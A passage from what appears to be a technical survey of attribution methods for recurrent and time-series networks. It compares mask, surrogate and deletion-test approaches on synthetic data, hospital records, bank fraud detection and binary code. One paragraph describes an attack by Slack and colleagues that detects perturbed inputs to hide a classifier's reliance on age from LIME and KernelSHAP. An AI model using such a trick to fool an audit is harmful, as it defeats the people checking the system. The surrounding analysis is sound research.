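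The mask values in ContraLSP come from

$$m = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, \mu' + \epsilon)\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise during training and $\mu'$ is a learned value, which a small network adjusts to follow trends over time. Cutting the result off at 0 and 1 favours masks that clearly keep or clearly hide each reading. The whole method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\Phi(x,m))\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{R}(m) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{cntr}$$

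where $\mathcal{R}(m)$ is the expected number of readings that the mask doesn't fully hide.

If a very ill patient's hidden readings are replaced with values like those of a healthier patient, the remaining readings have to support the prediction against contrary evidence. This is harder than supporting it without other evidence, and may require a larger mask. Liu and colleagues admit that their replacements may not be different enough, because the clusters are based on similarity, not labels.

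### Results on synthetic data

The three mask studies all use a dataset called State, adapted from Tonekaboni and colleagues. Each series has three features and 200 steps, and switches between two hidden states. The label depends on the second feature in one state and on the third in the other. The network being explained is a GRU, with 200 hidden units in two of the three studies. The table gives precision and recall, each averaged over all thresholds for counting a score as high.

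| Method | Precision, Crabbé and van der Schaar | Recall | Precision, Enguehard | Recall | Precision, Liu and colleagues | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
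| Learned replacements | | | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| ContraLSP | | | | | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Dynamask's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.71 to 0.36 on nearly the same data. Enguehard attributes the differences from the original results to errors in Dynamask's code, but this doesn't explain the second fall, since Liu and colleagues also used his software. These differences between studies are larger than most differences between methods, so the ranking is not very reliable.

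FIT's low precision is partly due to a disagreement about when the relevant feature counts as important. Tonekaboni and colleagues count it only at the moment when the state changes. By that standard, FIT's average precision was 0.171, and no other method exceeded 0.041. Crabbé and van der Schaar count it at every step. This fits the data better, because each label depends on the feature's current value whether or not the state has just changed.

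For the same reason, State is a weak test of memory. A method can do well on it without ever attributing a late prediction to an early reading. With the transition probabilities that Tonekaboni and colleagues published, the next state doesn't even depend on the current one.

The recall figures are also less informative than they look. If a method's highest score is 1, its recall averaged over all thresholds equals the average score of the relevant inputs. A method therefore gets a perfect average recall only if it scores every relevant input as 1, even when some matter much more than others.

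Another test by Crabbé and van der Schaar uses a formula instead of a trained network. The formula's output is the sum of the squares of the relevant inputs. Dynamask's recall was 0.58 when few features were relevant and 0.68 when few time steps were, while the other methods scored 0.14–0.16. All the methods had a precision of at least 0.99. But an input of 3 contributes nine times as much to this output as an input of 1, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each relevant input exactly its square. Liu and colleagues' version of the test has roughly 125 relevant inputs. Among that many normally distributed values, the average square is about 13% of the largest, so a perfectly accurate attribution should have a recall of about 0.13, which is what Integrated Gradients got in their version. ContraLSP's recall of 0.97–1.00 shows that it finds nearly all the relevant inputs but discards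 the differences between them.

The mask methods' scores also depend heavily on their settings. The next table shows results on State with the second setting held at 1.

| Method | Weight of the penalty on mask size | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned replacements | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Learned replacements | 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Learned replacements | 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| ContraLSP | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
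| ContraLSP | 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| ContraLSP | 5 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

When the right answer is known, we can choose the setting that comes closest to it. Hospital records offer no such check.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the contrastive replacements contribute. Without the contrastive term, ContraLSP's precision on State fell only from 0.90 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.81 to 0.80. Without the network that adjusts the mask to trends, precision fell to 0.77. So most of ContraLSP's success on this dataset doesn't seem to come from its replacement values.

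### Results on the hospital records

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested the methods on a recurrent network that predicts death within the next 48 hours. For each patient, they replaced the 50 readings that each method ranked highest with the previous measurement of the same feature. They measured the fall in AUROC, the probability that the network gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. AUROC fell by 0.133 with FIT's ranking, 0.095 with occlusion's and 0.056 with Integrated Gradients'.

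This test included only patients whose predicted risk changed sharply, which suits FIT because FIT scores changes. When the top 5% of readings were removed instead, FIT barely beat DeepLIFT, 0.046 to 0.045. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. On a second task, predicting treatments such as ventilation, FIT did slightly worse than several gradient methods when the top 50 readings were removed.

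Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the 200-unit GRU by replacing the top 20% of readings. In one test they used the patient's own average for that feature over the 48 hours, and in the other they used zero. The table shows how many predictions changed.

| Method | Changed with the patient's average (%) | Changed with zeros (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.2 | 2.9 |
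| FIT | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Dynamask | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Learned replacements | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| ContraLSP | 2.0 | 7.2 |

FIT did worst here, after doing best on the mortality test that its developers designed. Switching from the patient's average to zeros more than doubled the number of changed predictions for every method, so the choice of replacement matters at least as much as most of the differences between methods. Even with the best method, replacing the fifth of the record rated most important left at least 92.8% of predictions unchanged. The patient's average may leave much of the evidence in place, and a network that predicts survival for most patients may need little evidence to make that prediction. The paper introducing TIMING, a more recent method, also criticises these scores.

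Enguehard's results suggest that zeros have more effect because they remove more of what makes a patient unusual. The data are standardised, so a zero is the average over all patients. Many measurements hardly vary over 48 hours, so a patient's own average stays close to the values it replaces. In the earlier example, replacing a heart rate of 120 with 110 still leaves a fast heart rate.

He also tried his method with the replacement fixed at zero, so that it learned only the mask. In his version of the comparison, the share of changed predictions was as follows.

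| Replacement used to find the mask | Changed with the patient's average (%) | Changed with zeros (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Local average (Dynamask) | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Always zero | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Learned, from past and future readings | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Learned, from past readings only | 2.0 | 5.7 |

Most of the improvement over Dynamask came without a learned replacement, so learning the replacement added little on these records. The comparison is imperfect because the version that replaces values with zero also uses a different penalty on the size of the mask.

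Liu and colleagues' small lead over Enguehard's method also calls for some caution, because they chose ContraLSP's settings for the hospital data using two of the scores they then reported. Their weight for the penalty on mask size was 0.005, compared with 1 and 2 on the synthetic datasets, so the best setting on synthetic data would have been a poor guide to the best one here.

Enguehard's method ranked anion gap, bicarbonate, platelet count, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate as the most important features on average. The medical literature supports most of these, although studies conflict on the anion gap. However, agreement with medical knowledge is weak evidence about what the GRU used, for the same reasons that it is weak evidence when an attribution in text looks sensible or odd.

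The method also gave higher scores to later hours. When Enguehard masked the last 12 hours, the GRU predicted survival for every patient it had previously predicted would die. Masking early hours had little effect, so the low scores for those hours seem largely correct for this network. But the last 12 hours also contain older blood test results that were carried forward, so the experiment does not show that only recent measurements matter.

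### Measuring the drift from real data

If perturbation fails because it creates unfamiliar inputs, as Arras and colleagues suggested for subtraction, it should help to measure how unfamiliar each replacement makes the record. Liu and colleagues did this on the data whose output follows a known formula. Enguehard's learned replacements had the distribution closest to the original data, with a KL divergence of 0.022 when few time steps were relevant, compared with 0.039 for ContraLSP's, 0.052 for zeros and 0.073 for averages.

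Liu and colleagues do not conclude that Enguehard's replacements are best. Those replacements are close to real data because they come from the record they are supposed to hide, so they may preserve the information in it. Replacing each reading with itself would be the most realistic choice, but every reading would then score zero. Pham and colleagues found the same problem when BERT guessed the missing word correctly.

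The newest methods train one explainer for a whole dataset instead of fitting a mask to each record. TimeX, which Queen and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a second model to behave like the one it explains, along with the masks. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, build on it with TimeX++. They start from the information bottleneck, the principle that an explanation $X'$ should contain as little as possible of the input $X$ while still determining the prediction $Y$:

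$$\min_{X'}\; I(X;X') - \alpha\, I(X';Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. It is hard to compute for long series, so TimeX++ uses a substitute. One network proposes a mask $M$, and another turns the input and the mask into a complete new series $\tilde X$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{LC}\big(f(X), f(\tilde X)\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_M + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{KL} + \mathcal{L}_{bound})$$

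The first term keeps the prediction the same, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ controls the size of the mask and favours unbroken stretches. $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ penalises series whose distribution differs from that of a reference, which keeps the readings selected by the mask and fills the rest with random values from the dataset. $\mathcal{L}_{bound}$ keeps each new series close to its own reference.

Zheng and colleagues measured drift in three ways. The table shows their results on SeqComb-UV, a synthetic dataset with one feature, with a Transformer as the classifier. A higher likelihood means the new series fits the real data better, and lower values are better for the other two measures.

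| Replacement | Log-likelihood | KL divergence | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Average | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Random values from the dataset | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| TimeX++ | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Random values from the dataset are the closest to real data by one measure and the furthest by the other two. Individual values can be ordinary even if they form an unusual series. TimeX++ does best on two of the measures, but its training penalises KL divergence directly.

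Less drift doesn't rule out leaks either, because the network that generates the new series receives the complete original and could put information about the prediction into the supposedly hidden part. The penalty for departing from random background values makes this harder, but not impossible.

Zheng and colleagues also explained an LSTM and a convolutional network. The next table shows average precision on two synthetic datasets with planted patterns.

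| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | WinIT | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes, LSTM | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FreqShapes, Transformer | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| FreqShapes, convolutional | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| SeqComb-MV, LSTM | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| SeqComb-MV, Transformer | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
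| SeqComb-MV, convolutional | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Dynamask did badly on FreqShapes with all three networks, so recurrence can't be the reason. Integrated Gradients and TimeX did better with the LSTM than with the Transformer on that dataset. On SeqComb-MV, however, TimeX++ was much less precise with the LSTM than with the other two networks. TimeX's training did not converge there, which accounts for its score of 0.13. On real heart recordings, TimeX++ scored 0.65–0.67 with all three networks.

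TimeX++ can also partly address the objection about direction. In a second mode, it searches for changes $E$ within the mask that move the prediction to a chosen class. The changed series is $X + M \odot E$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The sign of each change shows whether a reading would have to rise or fall. With the Transformer, these changes produced the chosen class in 85–99% of cases, depending on the dataset.

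Zheng and colleagues retrained TimeX++ without the KL penalty to test how much staying close to real data helps. With the Transformer, average precision fell from 0.89 to 0.83 on FreqShapes, from 0.76 to 0.75 on SeqComb-MV and from 0.66 to 0.64 on heart recordings. Reducing drift therefore helped, but mostly only slightly. They did not repeat this experiment with the LSTM or test TimeX++ on the MIMIC-III mortality task, so we don't know whether less drift would improve explanations of the hospital GRUs.

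## Fitting simple models to perturbed sequences in fraud detection and program analysis

The mask methods for hospital records search for one combination of readings to keep. Surrogate methods instead fit a linear model to the network's outputs on many random combinations. The two best known are LIME and KernelSHAP.

### How the linear model is fitted

We can describe each perturbed copy by a list $z$ of ones and zeros, where $z_i = 1$ keeps input $i$ and $z_i = 0$ removes it. Both methods choose the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise

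$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(F(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here $F(z)$ is the network's output for the copy, $M$ is the number of inputs, and $\pi(z)$ is the copy's weight in the fit.

The methods differ mainly in the weight. For LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, so copies close to the original count for more. They also limit how many words can have a nonzero coefficient. For KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use

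$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of inputs kept. With four inputs, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite for the original and for the copy with everything removed, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on both.

If we run the network on all $2^M$ copies, these weights make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values, even when the linear model fits badly. In the earlier example with the output $x_1x_2$, each input has a Shapley value of 0.5, so the linear model predicts 0.5 for a copy with one input left, while the network outputs 0. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes the additive model as a summary of average contributions, and such a summary can be correct without matching the network's output on every copy.

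In practice KernelSHAP uses a small random sample of the copies, so its coefficients change from one sample to the next. They only approximate the Shapley values, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains. Sarpong and Commey add that the result depends on how we evaluate the network with inputs missing. Ideally, Lundberg and Lee would average the network's output over plausible values of the missing inputs, given the ones we keep. Replacing each missing input with its overall average is a shortcut that assumes the inputs are independent and the network is linear. A GRU that reads a customer's bank history violates both assumptions.

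### What the hidden state keeps

Recurrence adds two difficulties. The first is that the number of possible perturbed copies doubles with each added event. A sequence of 20 events has about a million, and one of 139 events has about $7 \times 10^{41}$.

The other arises when a deployed network reads one event at a time and stores its hidden state between events. An explainer can then easily perturb only the current event and leave the stored state, which carries all the earlier events, unchanged. Suppose a one-unit network computes $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$, its stored state is 4, and the current input is 1, so the output is 3. Replacing the current input with zero lowers the output to 2. The input therefore gets a score of 1, and the remaining 2, which comes from the stored state, is left unexplained.

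In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) discuss three ways to treat the state. The first is to freeze it, as in the example, and explain only the current event. The second is to treat the whole state as one extra input, which would get a score of 2 here, but this doesn't show which past events are responsible. The third, which they chose, is to perturb the whole sequence and rerun the network from the start.

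### A fraud detector at a bank

Bento and colleagues explained a GRU that detects account takeover, in which a criminal gets into someone's bank account and moves money out. The data contain about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% are logins, 20% are transactions, and 10% are enrolments, such as a password change or a login from a new device. On test data the network caught 79.9% of the fraud at a false positive rate of 0.89%.

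TimeSHAP arranges a customer's history as a grid with one row per feature and one column per event, and applies KernelSHAP to it in three ways:

- For event scores, it replaces whole columns, so that all the features of an event disappear together.
- For feature scores, it replaces whole rows, so that a feature such as the amount disappears from the entire history.
- For cell scores, it replaces single entries, such as the amount of the latest transaction.

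The replacement is always the feature's average over the training data.

A grid of 60 events and 10 features has 600 cells, far too many to treat separately. TimeSHAP therefore looks for important cells only where an important event meets an important feature, and groups the rest. In the paper's example, the method merges the 53 oldest events and finds two important events and three important features. That leaves 13 inputs: six single cells, one group for the remaining cells of each important event or feature, one for the oldest events, and one for everything else.

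### Pruning old events

TimeSHAP shortens the sequence before it computes event scores. It first splits the history just before the latest event and treats each part as a single input. Two inputs require only four copies of the sequence, so it can calculate both Shapley values exactly. It then moves the split back one event at a time until the absolute value of the older part's score is below a tolerance $\eta$, and merges the events in that part into one input.

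Here is an invented history of four events. The network gives a fraud score of 0.10 when all four are replaced by averages, and each event then adds a fixed amount:

1. An enrolment from a new device: +0.20
2. A login from the customer's usual address: −0.19
3. Another login: +0.05
4. A large transaction: +0.50

With $\eta = 0.025$, the algorithm makes two cuts.

| Older part | Neither part kept | Older part only | Recent part only | Both parts | Score of the older part |
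|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events 1–3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Events 1–2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

The older part's score is the average of what it adds when the recent part is absent and when it is present. In the second row, these amounts are 0.11 − 0.10 and 0.66 − 0.65, so the score is 0.01. This is below the tolerance, so events 1 and 2 become one input, and the number of copies needed for exact scores falls from 16 to 8.

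The final explanation gives 0.01 to the first two events together, 0.05 to the third and 0.50 to the fourth. These values add up to the right total, but they don't show the effect of the enrolment, which raised the score more than anything except the transaction. An analyst would probably want to know that somebody had added a new device. The algorithm never tests event 1 alone, because it stops at the first cut that passes.

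Pruning is less likely to discard redundant evidence. If the older and recent parts of the sequence would each be enough to raise the alarm, the older part's Shapley value is half the total credit, so pruning keeps it.

Bento and colleagues measured the effect of pruning on 1,000 histories the network had flagged. TimeSHAP could use at most 32,000 copies per explanation, enough for exact scores with up to 14 events. The last row of the table is the standard deviation of the scores over 10 runs, divided by their mean.

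| | No pruning | $\eta = 0.005$ | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.025$ | $\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (events) | 182.1 | 69.0 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| Median length (events) | 138.5 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Histories short enough for exact scores (%) | 10.0 | 27.3 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 78.8 |
| Relative standard deviation | 1.71 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

They chose 0.025, which cut the median number of possible copies from around $10^{41}$ to about 16,000. They report this reduction in counts of events rather than running times.

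The improvement in stability is less impressive. A relative standard deviation of 0.98 means that a score typically varies between runs by about as much as its own size. Exact scores shouldn't vary at all, so scores for histories still too long to compute exactly presumably vary more than this average. Some of the improvement may also come from how stability is measured. Dividing by the mean makes events with scores near zero look very unstable, and pruning removes many of these events from the calculation. The scores of the important events may therefore have stabilized less than the table suggests.

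### What the fraud scores showed

On average, the current event accounted for 41% of the fraud score and earlier events for 59%, so perturbing only the current event would have missed more than half of what determined the score. Events older than the five most recent had an average contribution close to zero, but some histories had important events as far back as 20 steps.

One history of 286 events had a fraud score of 0.84. TimeSHAP merged the oldest 277 events and gave the highest attribution, 0.48, to an enrolment four events before the end. The login and two transactions that followed had attributions of 0.049, 0.089 and 0.24, and the current transaction had only 0.001. The bank's fraud analysts recognise an enrolment followed by a login and a transaction as a typical account takeover. The network had apparently already classified the account as compromised before the current transaction.

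Two other findings are stronger evidence about the network than this agreement with the analysts. Two features scored zero in every history, and Bento and colleagues then found that both had the same value throughout the data. The customer's age got a high average score, and a later audit found that the false positive rate differed for older customers. The audit is consistent with the attribution, but the same difference could arise if the network relied on something correlated with age.

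### Finding where functions begin

In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) wanted to explain networks used in computer security, where a single-byte error can mislead an analyst. A compiled program is a long string of bytes with nothing marking where one function ends and the next begins. They trained four bidirectional recurrent networks, one for each compiler optimisation level from O0 to O3, to find the first byte of each function. All four had precision and recall of at least 98.5%.

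A byte's meaning depends on its neighbours. The byte 31 (in hexadecimal) often occurs in the middle of a function, but 31 followed by ed and 5e marks the start of a standard function. A linear model can't express this, because it gives each byte a fixed contribution whatever its neighbours are. Suppose a simplified network outputs 1 if both ed and 5e are present and 0 otherwise. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be 1 when ed and 5e, respectively, are present and 0 when they are absent. If the four possible combinations count equally, the best linear fit is $-0.25 + 0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2$.

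| Bytes kept | Network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |

The linear model is wrong by 0.25 on every copy, and drawing more copies won't help.

LEMNA makes two changes to LIME. The first is a mixture of regressions, in which $K$ linear models share the copies between them:

$$y \sim \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\beta_k x,\, \sigma_k^2)$$

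Here $y$ is the network's output for a copy $x$, $\beta_k$ holds the coefficients of the $k$-th linear model, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of its errors, and $\pi_k$ is its share of the mixture. Fitting alternates between assigning copies to the models and refitting each model to its assigned copies. LEMNA then takes its scores from the linear model that best matches the network near the original input.

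The second change is the fused lasso, a limit on how much the coefficients of neighbouring inputs can differ:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

The simplified network shows why both changes are useful. One linear model can always predict 0, which is right for every copy with a byte missing. A second model then only has to predict 1 for the original. It could do this by giving all the weight to ed, all of it to 5e, or half to each, and the fused lasso favours the equal split. The fused lasso alone would not have helped here, because the single linear model already had equal coefficients and was still wrong.

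But the limit can also be too strict. Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001 for the byte sequences. Taken literally, this means no two coefficients in the same linear model can differ by more than 0.0001, even at opposite ends of a 200-byte sequence, so the ranking of the bytes depends on very small differences.

### How close the approximation was

Guo and colleagues compared the surrogate's output with the network's for each input they explained. LEMNA and LIME each used 500 perturbed copies per input. The table gives the root mean square error, on outputs between 0 and 1.

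| Method | O0 | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.175 |
| LEMNA | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

LEMNA's error was 8 to 17 times smaller, but this measures the error only at the original input, not on the perturbed copies. KernelSHAP would have an error of exactly zero by this measure, because its weights force the linear model to match the network at that input. Yet Guo and colleagues mention that KernelSHAP did worse than LIME in their applications. LEMNA can also use the best of six linear models for each input. If its prediction comes from the chosen model, a close match at a single point is not very surprising.

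Their other tests are more informative about the scores. When they kept only the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest and filled the rest of the sequence at random, the networks still gave the original answer in 85–90% of cases. LEMNA beat both LIME and random selection in this test.

Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to repair errors. For each mistake, they took the five bytes to which LEMNA attributed it, replaced them with random values to create a few new training examples, and trained the network further. With the O2 setting, missed function starts fell from 107 to 59 and false alarms from 129 to 62. This suggests that the bytes were relevant, although they don't report the effect of randomising five other bytes instead.

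Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, ranked the methods differently. They explained an LSTM that detects security flaws in pieces of source code up to 50 tokens long. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and averaged the LSTM's remaining score, so lower is better. LIME scored 0.571, LEMNA 0.764 and KernelSHAP 0.869. Integrated Gradients scored 0.574 and LRP 0.625, so LIME did as well as the methods that use the network's internals. LEMNA also gave high scores to many more tokens than the other methods, which Warnecke and colleagues attribute to the fused lasso. They wrote their own version of LEMNA, with three linear models instead of six, and tested it on a different task, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other.

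Their most worrying result is that explanations of the same input change from run to run. They explained the same inputs several times and compared the ten highest-ranked tokens. On average, two runs of LIME shared 4.5 of the ten, two runs of KernelSHAP 4.4 and two runs of LEMNA 4.2. Two random choices of ten tokens from 50 would share two on average. Only the randomly perturbed copies of the input differed between runs, so an analyst who ran the explanation again would, on average, see more than half of the top ten tokens replaced.

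### Letting the explanation mention order

For text, LIME describes a perturbed copy of a sentence only by which words it contains. *ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) shows that this leaves out word order. An LSTM rates "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors, a related method that produces rules instead of scores, gives the same rule for both, that the sentence contains "never" and "fails". ReX adds to the first rule that "fails" comes directly after "never", and to the second that it doesn't.

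ReX changes the surrogate's inputs and the sampling in an existing method but keeps the fitting procedure. It adds yes-or-no inputs for where a word is, such as whether "only" is in second place or later, and for how far apart two words are. When sampling, ReX makes the usual replacements, then deletes some words and swaps two others, so the copies vary in length and order.

Liu and Zhang then checked how often the surrogate predicted the same class as the network on perturbed copies. The next table shows the results for the sentiment LSTM and for a recurrent network that detects anomalies in heart recordings. AUROC measures how well the surrogate separates the two classes, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

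| Method | Sentiment: accuracy (%) | Sentiment: AUROC | Heart: accuracy (%) | Heart: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 58.5 | 0.60 | 62.3 | 0.58 |
| LIME with ReX | 75.1 | 0.89 | 80.1 | 0.76 |
| KernelSHAP | 63.6 | 0.61 | 62.9 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP with ReX | 86.1 | 0.88 | 77.4 | 0.72 |

These are big improvements, but the test seems to favour ReX. In the earlier version, *REX* (2022), the test copies came from ReX's own sampling, which deletes and swaps words. The ordinary surrogate's inputs have the form "the third word is still 'fails'". If we delete the first word, every later word moves up one place, and the surrogate treats them all as missing. It was not designed for sentences of a different length. The heart results also come from only nine recordings.

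LIME's accuracy rose by 17 points on the LSTM and by 8 to 20 points on four Transformers, so the improvement was not specific to recurrent networks. Leaving order out of the explanation is therefore a weakness of the surrogate that matters for any network sensitive to order.

ReX seems to help people. Liu and Zhang showed 19 computer science students the rules for five sentences and asked them to predict the LSTM's answers on new sentences. When the students gave an answer, they were right 48% of the time with ordinary rules and 87% with ReX's. One reason, according to the earlier version of the paper, is that in about a quarter of all answers, students applied an ordinary rule to a sentence of a different length, for which it was not valid.

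### When the copies are unrealistic

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful a linear surrogate is from its fit on the perturbed copies. That fit measures how well the surrogate describes the network's behaviour on the copies. If the copies are unlike real data, even a perfect fit does little to explain why the network made its prediction on the real input.

For example, the subtraction LSTM's output changed when occlusion blanked a distractor, so even a surrogate that reproduced those outputs perfectly would give the distractor a high score, because it would also reproduce the network's reaction to blanks.

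Machine code has no blank value. LEMNA "nullifies" bytes, and if this means setting them to 00, it replaces them with another valid byte. Compilers often fill the space before a function with the bytes 8d b4 26 00 00 00 00, and the explanations showed that the networks had learned to treat this padding as a sign that a function was about to start. Setting bytes to 00 can therefore add evidence of a function start instead of removing it. TimeSHAP's average events have a similar problem because they can be partly a login and partly a transaction, and no customer's history contains such an event.

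A surrogate can also fit the perturbed copies perfectly without explaining the prediction. Warnecke and colleagues explained a non-recurrent network that detects malicious Android apps. Removing features from a harmless app rarely made the network classify it as malicious. For one such app, KernelSHAP gave every feature a score of zero. If the network's output is the same for every perturbed copy, a linear model with all coefficients at zero fits perfectly.

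Someone could exploit the difference between perturbed copies and real inputs to hide what a model relies on. Warnecke and colleagues describe such an attack by Slack and colleagues, who found that the two are easy to tell apart. For example, a bank could hide its fraud detector's reliance on age by adding a second model that ignores age and using it whenever a history contains an average event. LIME or KernelSHAP would then fit the second model almost exclusively and give age an importance score near zero, while the original model would still score real customers.

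ReX doesn't solve this problem. Liu and Zhang write that realistic perturbations are hard to find in some domains, such as stock prices. For text, they use BERT to generate replacement words, but then delete and swap words at random, which can still make the text ungrammatical. A more demanding test would compare the surrogate with the network on real sequences that resemble the one being explained. But for a customer with 286 events, there may be no real history similar enough to use.

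## Tests that score explanations by deleting inputs

On real data we rarely know the correct attribution, so researchers often judge explanations with a deletion test. They remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction or the accuracy falls. Several comparisons in earlier sections use this test, including most of those on hospital records. Researchers usually take a fast fall as a sign of a good explanation, but it can have other causes.

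### Removing up to three words from a film review

Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test alongside their subtraction task. They used a bidirectional LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. They deleted one, two or three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences that had at least ten words, then joined the remaining words.

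In sentences that the LSTM classified correctly, the test deletes the words with the highest scores for the true class, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, it deletes the words with the lowest scores, which should raise accuracy. The table gives the change in accuracy on a scale where deleting random words is 0 and deleting words chosen by occlusion, computed on the probability, is 100.

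| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores first | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, on the probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, on the raw class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute values | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half to the gate | −3 | 3 |

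Occlusion scores 100 by definition, because Arras and colleagues used it as the upper mark of their scale. They chose it because it computes its scores in much the same way as the test does.

Occlusion and contextual decomposition both did well here but failed the subtraction task, so a good deletion score on one task doesn't guarantee correct attributions on another. Sentiment classification may be more like addition than subtraction, since a network can classify many reviews by adding up the sentiment of their words, regardless of word order.

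### Scoring a method with its own operation

If the test deletes only one word, it is circular for omission. Omission ranks highest the word whose deletion lowers the output most, and the test then deletes that word and measures how much the output falls. No other method can score better, whatever the network has learned. With two or three deletions, interactions between words can let another method score higher, but the test still favors omission. Arras and colleagues' occlusion method blanks words while their test deletes them, but they report similar results when the test blanks words too.

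The subtraction task shows how misleading these tests can be. If we blanked the step with the largest absolute score and measured how much the output changed, occlusion would get the best possible result, because it picks the step whose blanking changes the output most. Yet about three quarters of its attribution on that task goes to distractors.

The choice of output can also favour a method. On misclassified sentences, occlusion scored 100 when computed on the probability and 50 on the raw score, although both versions blanked the same words. To correct a mistake, the true class has to overtake the others, but its raw score doesn't reflect theirs. LRP also explains the raw score and scored 49, almost the same as occlusion on the raw score. Its apparent weakness on these sentences therefore probably comes from the output it explains.

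On correct sentences, LRP's score of 97 is better evidence for LRP than occlusion's 100 is for occlusion, because occlusion finds influential words by removing them, as the test does, while LRP finds them without removing any.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Deletion tests also share occlusion's problem with out-of-distribution inputs. If accuracy falls when we remove the top-ranked inputs, those inputs may have mattered, or the network may have failed because the altered sequence is unlike its training data. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes classifiers whose probability for the predicted class dropped from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the changed readings were relevant.

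One answer is to retrain the network, as Hooker and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They replace the top-ranked inputs in the training and test data, train a new network on the altered data, and measure its accuracy. The replacement values were in the new network's training data, so they shouldn't cause errors just by being unfamiliar. If the new network is less accurate than the original, the removed inputs presumably contained useful information.

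ROAR would help with the subtraction task because a network trained on sequences with blanked distractors could learn to ignore the blanks and still subtract correctly. Its low error would show that the distractors contained nothing useful, whereas the ordinary test would give occlusion a good score for ranking them highly.

However, ROAR tests a different network from the one we want to explain. Suppose every positive review in a dataset contains both "delicious" and "wonderful", and the original network uses only "delicious". An accurate attribution ranks "delicious" first. If we delete that word everywhere and retrain, the new network can learn to use "wonderful" instead. Its accuracy then doesn't fall, so the accurate attribution gets the same result as a useless one.

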